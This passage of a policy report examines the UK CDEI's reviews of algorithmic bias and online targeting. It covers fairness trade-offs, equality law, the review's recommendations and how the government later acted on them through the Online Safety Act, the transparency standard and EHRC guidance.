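No real lender has perfect foresight, and with an imperfect score, calibration and equalised odds come into conflict too. Suppose that a score sorts the same applicants into two bands. In both groups, 80% of people in the high band would repay and 30% in the low band, so the score is calibrated. The lender approves everyone in the high band and nobody else:

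| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the high band | 60 | 20 |
| Applicants in the low band | 40 | 80 |
| Good borrowers who get a loan | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Bad borrowers who get a loan | 12 of 40 (30%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, but a good borrower in B is half as likely to get a loan as one in A.

The dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, involved two measures of fairness. Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate. But the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high score. Both findings can be true. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can avoid the conflict entirely.

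The four measures also can't explain why groups differ. If police arrest one group more readily, the records will overstate its reoffending, yet a score can still be perfectly calibrated to them. The CDEI therefore insisted that data scientists should not choose a measure on their own. The choice is a policy decision that depends on what is being decided and on what the people affected would consider fair.

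### When correcting bias becomes discrimination

Developers can try to correct bias by changing the training data, the way the model learns, or its final decisions. The lender that approved 50 people in each group changed the final decisions, in effect by setting a different pass mark for each group, which may be illegal in the UK.

Suppose group A is men and group B is women. The 10 good borrowers refused in group A would have got loans if they had been women. That looks like direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the Equality Act protects men as well as women. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it generally can't justify direct discrimination this way unless it is based on age. The Act allows some "positive action" to help disadvantaged groups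 take part, but positive discrimination is generally unlawful even when the intention is good.

The CDEI could not say exactly which techniques were legal. It thought that adjusting a model explicitly by protected characteristic was risky, but that resampling the training data to make it representative was probably acceptable, because any resulting discrimination would be indirect and likely justifiable. Data protection law lets organisations use data such as ethnicity to monitor equality, but this provision does not cover decisions about individuals, so using the data to correct those decisions would need explicit consent or another exception.

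Developers had built many of the available tools for the United States, which has different rules. In the loan example, the lender with perfect foresight approves B at two-thirds of the rate for A. A tool that applied the US four-fifths rule would flag this lender even though the lender had made no mistakes, and the obvious way to bring the rates closer together could break British law. Even so, the CDEI warned against exaggerating the legal risk, and thought the law would generally support organisations that acted carefully and documented their reasons.

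### The seventeen recommendations

Ten recommendations are for the government and seven are for regulators:

| Addressee | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Central government | National guidance for councils (4); more diversity in the technology workforce (5); guidance on collecting protected characteristic data (6); partnerships to share data on bias (8); guidance on the Equality Act (10); changes to the law if guidance is not enough (11); mandatory transparency for public bodies (16) |
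| Home Office | Clear national responsibilities for data analytics in policing (3) |
| Government and Office for National Statistics | Wider access to secure research data for checking bias (7) |
| Cabinet Office and Crown Commercial Service | Minimum ethical standards in public contracts (17) |
| EHRC (equality regulator) | Updated recruitment guidance (1); capacity to investigate algorithms (12) |
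| ICO (data protection regulator) | Find out why recruiters do not apply its guidance consistently (2) |
| Other regulators, some jointly with industry bodies | Technical guidance for each sector (9); attention to algorithmic discrimination in supervision (13); tools such as audit standards (14); coordination (15) |

Recommendations 10 and 11 deal with the legal uncertainty about correcting bias. The CDEI recommended that the government issue guidance on what the Equality Act requires, including how organisations may collect data to measure bias and which corrections are lawful, and then judge whether the guidance was clear enough and left organisations enough room to act. If not, the government should consider new regulations or amending the Act. The CDEI thought it unacceptable that an organisation might have to look for bias and then be unable to correct what it found.

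Recommendation 12 reflects doubts about whether the EHRC could enforce the Act against algorithms. The EHRC's strategic plan for 2019–22 had no separate programme on data-driven technology, and it had the resources for full investigations only in a few priority areas. Individual complaints are unlikely to make up for this, since people often don't know that an algorithm has affected them. The CDEI suggested that the EHRC move resources to the subject, help other regulators with it and get more technical support, but did not say how much this would cost.

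The CDEI's strongest recommendation, number 16, was a mandatory transparency duty for every public body that uses an algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. These bodies would have to publish how they decided to use the algorithm, what type it is, how it fits into the whole decision, and what they have done to ensure fair treatment. The CDEI argued that people can't opt out of essential public services, and that nobody could reliably find out which algorithms the public sector was using. It left the government to define "significant" more precisely and to run a pilot.

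The duty would not require bodies to publish every detail of an algorithm, because doing so might help people to cheat. The CDEI took its standard from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that information should be easy to find, understandable, relevant to people's concerns and open to checking.

Public bodies often buy their algorithms, and suppliers may refuse to explain them for commercial reasons. Under Recommendation 17, the government's model contracts would include minimum standards for transparency, explainability and continued testing for fairness. The public body would remain accountable for its decisions whatever the contract said.

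### What the Bridges judgment added

The CDEI gave much attention to *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 11 August 2020, because very few court cases had dealt with algorithmic bias. The court ruled that the force's trials of live facial recognition in public places had been unlawful. One ground was that the force had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex.

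The force lost on this point because it had failed to check whether the software was biased, even though there was no evidence that it was. The CDEI inferred that public bodies must consider possible bias before they use an algorithm and keep looking for it afterwards. If so, existing law already required much of what the CDEI wanted from the public sector. But the duty doesn't apply to most private companies, so the judgment did little to clarify what a bank or a recruiter had to do.

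### Why the CDEI did not ask for a new law

Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge, had called for a regulator of algorithms. The CDEI disagreed, because what counts as a fair decision differs between sectors, and an algorithm is usually only one part of a decision that existing regulators oversee. It also feared that special rules would hold algorithms and people to different standards on discrimination. Existing law is also stronger than it may seem. For example, if an organisation's results suggest discrimination, the Equality Act requires the organisation to prove that there was none.

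The CDEI admitted that the law had gaps. If many employers buy the same hiring software, it could repeatedly reject the same person for some irrelevant trait that the Equality Act does not protect. Data protection law requires fair use of personal data and might cover this, but no court had tested the point.

One of the review's three independent advisers, who led a research organisation on work and technology, thought the CDEI should have called for legislation. The adviser made the case on the day the review was published, in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020) and in a version for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Accountability for algorithms* (2020). The adviser supported the findings but argued that "bias" suggests individual prejudice, and that by framing the problem this way the CDEI had missed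 the need to stop algorithms from amplifying inequality across society. The adviser also thought that guidance and self-regulation had not worked, and that the transparency duty should have extended to private companies. The month before, the Institute for the Future of Work had proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require organisations to assess effects on equality and make reasonable adjustments.

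The complaint about the word "bias" is only partly fair, because the CDEI's definition covers historical inequality as well as prejudice, and the review discusses it at length. But the CDEI left out arbitrary decisions and the question of whether hiring tools work. For example, software that scored applicants at random would not be biased in the CDEI's sense, even though it would be useless.

The argument about guidance is stronger, and some of the evidence for it comes from the review itself. The ICO had told organisations to give people a simple way to challenge automated decisions, and the CDEI found that recruiters rarely did so. Faculty also complained that developers often ignore ethical principles, although it proposed to solve this with technical standards like those it had just written for the CDEI. But no regulator had yet issued equality law guidance about algorithms in recruitment,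 so the adviser's claim that such guidance would fail was a prediction. The CDEI preferred to try guidance first and legislate if it failed, but recommendation 11 set no date for deciding whether the guidance had failed.

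## Which recommendations did the government carry out?

The government carried out some of the recommendations from both reviews, usually years later and in a narrower form than the CDEI had proposed. Ofcom now regulates some uses of recommendation systems, and central government departments have to publish records of their algorithms. The government has done much less about advertising or explaining what equality law requires of private firms.

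### The reply of July 2021

Oliver Dowden, the Secretary of State at DCMS, answered both reviews in one letter to Roger Taylor, the CDEI's chair, dated 1 July 2021. The government published the letter and its two appendices on 5 July, 17 months after the targeting review and seven months after the bias review. DCMS had promised to respond within six months and missed that deadline for both reviews.

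The UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021) is mostly a farewell to Taylor, whose term was about to end. Dowden wrote that the reviews had "helped to shape our policy development" and promised to announce further developments in due course. The government does not appear to have published a fuller response since.

Both appendices mainly describe what the government and regulators were already doing. Neither goes through the recommendations in order or lists the ones the government accepted, so readers have to match policies to recommendations themselves and can easily miss that some recommendations got no answer.

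The UK government's *Appendix B* (2021), which covers targeting, accepts much of what the CDEI wanted from a regulator. Under the draft Online Safety Bill, platforms would have to assess and reduce the risks that their recommendation systems create. Ofcom would write codes about companies' systems and processes, take account of free expression and privacy, and be able to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It could also demand a report on a platform from a "skilled person", a power that the CDEI had wanted to borrow from financial regulation. But Ofcom would decide how to arrange its codes, so it might never write one specifically about targeting.

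In other cases the government offered something weaker than the CDEI had asked for. It offered an Ofcom report on how much access researchers already had to platforms' data, rather than a power to make platforms share it. It welcomed voluntary advert archives and encouraged platforms to publish as much as possible, although the CDEI had wanted archives to be compulsory. It answered the call for a code on targeting by public bodies with a general framework on automated decisions. It also left advertising to a separate Online Advertising Programme instead of including it in the online safety rules.

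The UK government's *Appendix A* (2021), on bias, is shorter and leaves more out. The government promised to pilot ways of making public bodies' algorithms more transparent but did not commit to requiring this transparency. The Department for Education had commissioned the CDEI to write guidance for councils, though only on children's social care. The EHRC was drafting guidance on the Public Sector Equality Duty.

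The government did not address the recommendations that it issue its own guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms and that the Home Office settle who is responsible for data analytics in policing. It also did not address the recommendations for guidance on collecting data about protected characteristics and for wider access to the Office for National Statistics' secure data. It did mention that a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations would discuss how to take the review's recommendations forward.

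### The main recommendations and their results

| Recommendation | Answer in July 2021 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator to oversee targeting through a code | Yes, for user-generated content and search | Online Safety Act 2023; Ofcom codes in force since 2025 deal with recommendations of illegal content and content harmful to children |
| The same regulator to cover advertising | No; separate programme | The Act covers fraudulent adverts on the largest services; industry groups lead on other harms |
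| Power to make platforms give researchers data | A report by Ofcom | Since 2025 ministers can create an access scheme if they choose |
| Public archives of three kinds of advert | Support for voluntary archives | The Online Safety Act requires none |
| Labels on electoral adverts | Plans for "digital imprints" | Compulsory since November 2023, but without information about targeting |
| Formal coordination between regulators | Support for a new forum | The forum has four members and no legal powers of its own |
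| Mandatory transparency for public bodies | A pilot | Compulsory for central government, as a matter of policy |
| Government guidance on the Equality Act | No direct answer | EHRC guidance for public bodies from 2022 |
| Clear national responsibilities in policing | No answer | A promise in 2022 to support guidance led by the police |
| Minimum ethical standards in public contracts | A purchasing system for AI with ethics requirements | EHRC advice to write the equality duty into contracts |

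### Recommendation systems under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act, which Parliament passed in October 2023, requires platforms and search engines to assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, taking into account their algorithms and how quickly and widely content can spread. Services that children are likely to use must make a similar assessment of content harmful to children. These duties put into law the CDEI's argument that harm depends on distribution as well as content, at least for these two kinds of material.

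Ofcom's codes turn the duties into specific measures. Under its code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, some of the riskier platforms should check, when they test a change to their recommendation system, whether it would show people more illegal content. The children's code, in force since July 2025, has more effect on what people see. Platforms with a medium or high risk of hosting pornography, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, should keep such content out of children's recommendations. A platform may use other methods if it can show that they satisfy the law, a flexibility the CDEI had suggested.

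The law does much less about what platforms recommend to adults. In 2021 the government still planned to give the largest platforms duties over legal content that might harm adults, but it dropped them in late 2022 after critics objected that platforms would censor lawful speech. The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer adults optional tools for avoiding some kinds of content, such as material that encourages self-harm. This duty does not apply yet, because it depends on a register of those platforms, which Ofcom delayed into 2026, and on codes that are still to come. The CDEI had used a conspiracy video to explain why distribution matters, but a service can still recommend one such video after another to an adult if the videos are legal.

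The CDEI had also backed a "Fairness by Design" duty to make privacy choices easier to understand. The government pointed to its plans for competition law, which became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the CMA set rules of conduct for the most powerful technology firms, including rules about giving users clear information. These rules could achieve some of what the CDEI wanted, but the Act contains no duty of that name.

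### Advertising stayed mostly with the industry

The UK government considered whether to replace self-regulation through its Online Advertising Programme. The *Online Advertising Programme Impact Assessment* (2022) included options to continue holding advertisers responsible for the content and placement of adverts, or to keep the industry's codes but add a "backstop" regulator that could step in on certain codes or harms.

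Three years later, a taskforce with six industry-led working groups was still doing the work, according to the UK government's *Online Advertising Taskforce progress report 2025* (2025). By then, £4 in every £5 of advertising budgets went online. The targets the groups set themselves for trust, transparency and accountability may well improve the behaviour of firms that take part, but the CDEI's complaint in 2020 was about small advertisers with little reputation to lose, whom voluntary targets are least likely to reach.

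In one important exception, Parliament used the Online Safety Act to require the largest social media services and search engines to tackle fraudulent paid adverts, although the 2021 plan had left advertising out. The duty depends on a further code from Ofcom. It does not cover the discriminatory job adverts or the adverts for age-restricted products that the CDEI wanted people to be able to inspect in archives.

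The Elections Act 2022 introduced new labels for political adverts. Since November 2023, paid political material online has had to carry the name and address of its promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter published it. These labels, known as imprints, do not include the information about targeting that the CDEI had also wanted.

### Data for researchers: a power that ministers may use

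Ofcom eventually wrote the report that the government had offered in 2021. *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* examines what stops platforms from sharing data for research and how researchers might get more of it. Ministers laid the report before Parliament in 2025.

By then Parliament had already gone further than a report by passing the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that the Act allows the Secretary of State to make regulations requiring internet services to share information with researchers. The relevant section, *Information for research about online safety matters* (2025), came fully into force on 20 August 2025, five and a half years after the CDEI's review.

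The Act does not itself give researchers access to any platform's data. Ofcom noted that the government can create an access scheme "if it chooses to do so", and ministers have to consult before they make regulations. The CDEI had wanted the regulator to hold the power, so that researchers would not depend on a political decision. After the Act passed, Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act* reported that civil servants still had to turn the provisions into practical proposals, with a consultation expected later in the year. It also pointed out that the European Union had found similar provisions hard to implement. Project DISCO belongs to a trade association for technology companies, which have an interest in a narrow scheme.

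### Transparency became compulsory, for some

The recommendation on public sector transparency is the bias review's clearest success, though the government took several years to carry it out. The government published the first version of what is now the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. The standard is a template for public bodies to record how and why they use an algorithmic tool, who is responsible for it, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what risks they have assessed. A ministerial statement of 29 November (Hansard, 2021) described plans for several organisations to try out the standard before the government revised it.

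The government had also asked the public in September 2021 whether such reporting should be compulsory, and most respondents said it should. In June 2022 the government nevertheless decided not to legislate "at this time", because the work was at an early stage. According to an article in the Law Gazette, ministers had dropped one of the few good proposals in their data reforms while keeping others that weakened people's rights. The legal charity Public Law Project (2023) told a parliamentary committee that the standard would be of limited use unless it became compulsory and required more detail.

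In February 2024 ministers changed course and announced that all government departments would have to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, with plans to extend it across the public sector "over time" (UKAuthority, *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard*). The government published the detailed rules on 17 December 2024 in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*. This gap may be why sources differ on when the standard became mandatory. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, by Government Digital Service officials Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues, gives 2024, while *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives 2025.

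By April 2026, public bodies had published 125 records. The government had also met its own target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The public can now find out much more than it could in 2020. But the target counted only the tools that departments had identified, and it left out the public bodies attached to departments, even though the requirement applies to many of them. Nobody outside government can tell from the published records how many tools are missing.

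The CDEI wanted the obligation to cover the whole public sector, but the current requirement does not apply to councils or police forces. It is also government policy, not law, so a future government could withdraw it without asking Parliament.

### Equality guidance reached public bodies only

In autumn 2021 an MP asked what the government had done about the CDEI's request for guidance on the Equality Act, and whether it would amend the Act. A minister replied that the Act already covered discrimination by algorithm, that interpreting it was a matter for the courts, and that the government had no plans to change it. The minister added that the EHRC was writing guidance for the public sector (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2021).

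The EHRC had intended to publish that guidance in September 2021 but published it a year later. It also announced, in *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (2022), that it would monitor how public bodies used AI and that it had made AI a major strand of its three-year strategy. This was a change in priorities, since the CDEI had found no separate programme on AI in the previous strategy.

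The government then treated the request for guidance as settled. Its updates on the *Inclusive Britain action plan* list the EHRC's publication as guidance on "applying the Equality Act to algorithmic decision-making". The publication falls short of the CDEI's request, which was for guidance for all organisations, including an explanation of which methods of correcting bias are lawful. It is a guide to the duties of public bodies, so it is of little help to a bank that wants to know whether it may adjust its credit model to treat women more fairly.

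Later EHRC guidance has kept the same focus. EHRC's *New guidance on AI and equality available to public sector bodies* came out in 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* (Ali-Adib, 2025), by the regulator's solicitor, lists six case studies for councils among its examples of the regulator's AI work. The guidance does give practical help. In EHRC's *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2025), an imaginary police force realises that its facial recognition system may be reinforcing bias, stops using it while looking into retraining it on better data, and then monitors the results. The CDEI thought the *Bridges* judgment required this sort of continued checking.

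Private firms can turn to the ICO, which drafted new guidance on automated decisions in March 2026 to reflect the Data (Use and Access) Act (Singh, 2026, *Updated guidance on automated decision-making, including profiling*). But the ICO enforces data protection law and can't settle what the Equality Act allows.

### Policing and public contracts

In June 2022, the UK government accepted that the law on biometric technology could be hard for police and the public to understand, and promised to support police-led guidance, such as codes of conduct. The National Police Chiefs' Council adopted principles for using AI in 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had recommended supporting the police chiefs' own work only as a first step. It mainly asked the Home Office to define which national bodies were responsible for setting standards and to make sure they had the expertise to do so.

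The government's answer on public contracts was more concrete. By July 2021 the Crown Commercial Service, which arranges contracts for the public sector, had set up a purchasing system for AI. The government expected suppliers on it to reduce bias, explain their systems' results and be open about how they had built them. The CDEI had wanted minimum standards in the government's model contracts, but the purchasing system's terms don't automatically apply when a public body buys software by another route. *Artificial intelligence in public services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the EHRC has since recommended that public bodies make compliance with the equality duty a contractual requirement, but each buyer decides whether to follow that advice.

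The CDEI did some of the remaining work itself. In his letter, Dowden named AI assurance as one of the CDEI's priorities for 2021, and that December it published a plan for developing a market in independent checks on AI systems. In June 2023 it published a study of how organisations could get demographic data to test their systems for bias. Both followed up on problems identified in the bias review, but neither gave organisations the clear legal guidance that the CDEI had asked ministers and regulators to provide.

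### How much was the CDEI's doing

A policy that matches a recommendation isn't necessarily a result of it. Dowden credited the CDEI with helping to "significantly inform" online safety policy, but the UK government wrote that this policy "was taking place in parallel to the review". Both statements can be true, because CDEI staff shared evidence with officials while working on the review. The statements don't show which parts of the policy would have been different without the review. The government had proposed a duty of care and a regulator in 2019, before the CDEI reported, and had already planned labels for electoral adverts.

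The evidence of the reviews' influence is weakest for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority coordinate their work. Dowden presented it as progress on the bias review's recommendations, but the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom had set it up in July 2020, four months before the CDEI published that review. The targeting review, which had also asked for formal coordination, did come before the forum, but the timing alone doesn't show that it led to the forum's creation.

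Better evidence comes from cases where officials used the CDEI's work directly. The CDEI submitted its targeting review to the CMA's study of online platforms, and the taskforce that advised on the new competition rules drew on its evidence. The government's 2021 framework on automated decisions included case studies from the CDEI and a link to the bias review. The EHRC lists the review as a resource in its guidance on AI in public services. A link is modest evidence, because it shows that the government or the EHRC thought the review was useful, but not that the review changed their advice.

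The transparency standard is the strongest candidate for a CDEI recommendation that the government carried out. In the appendix on bias, the UK government described the CDEI's proposal for a mandatory transparency obligation and reported that the CDEI was helping the Central Digital and Data Office to develop and pilot transparency measures. But the government had already promised to pilot such measures in its National Data Strategy of September 2020, two months before the bias review. In March 2021 the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities, another body advising the government, also called for public sector transparency and guidance on the Equality Act, as the equalities minister Badenoch told Parliament in *Racial Discrimination* (2021). The government later listed the standard among its actions in response to that commission. The CDEI helped to design the standard, but it can't be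 given all the credit for the decision to introduce one.
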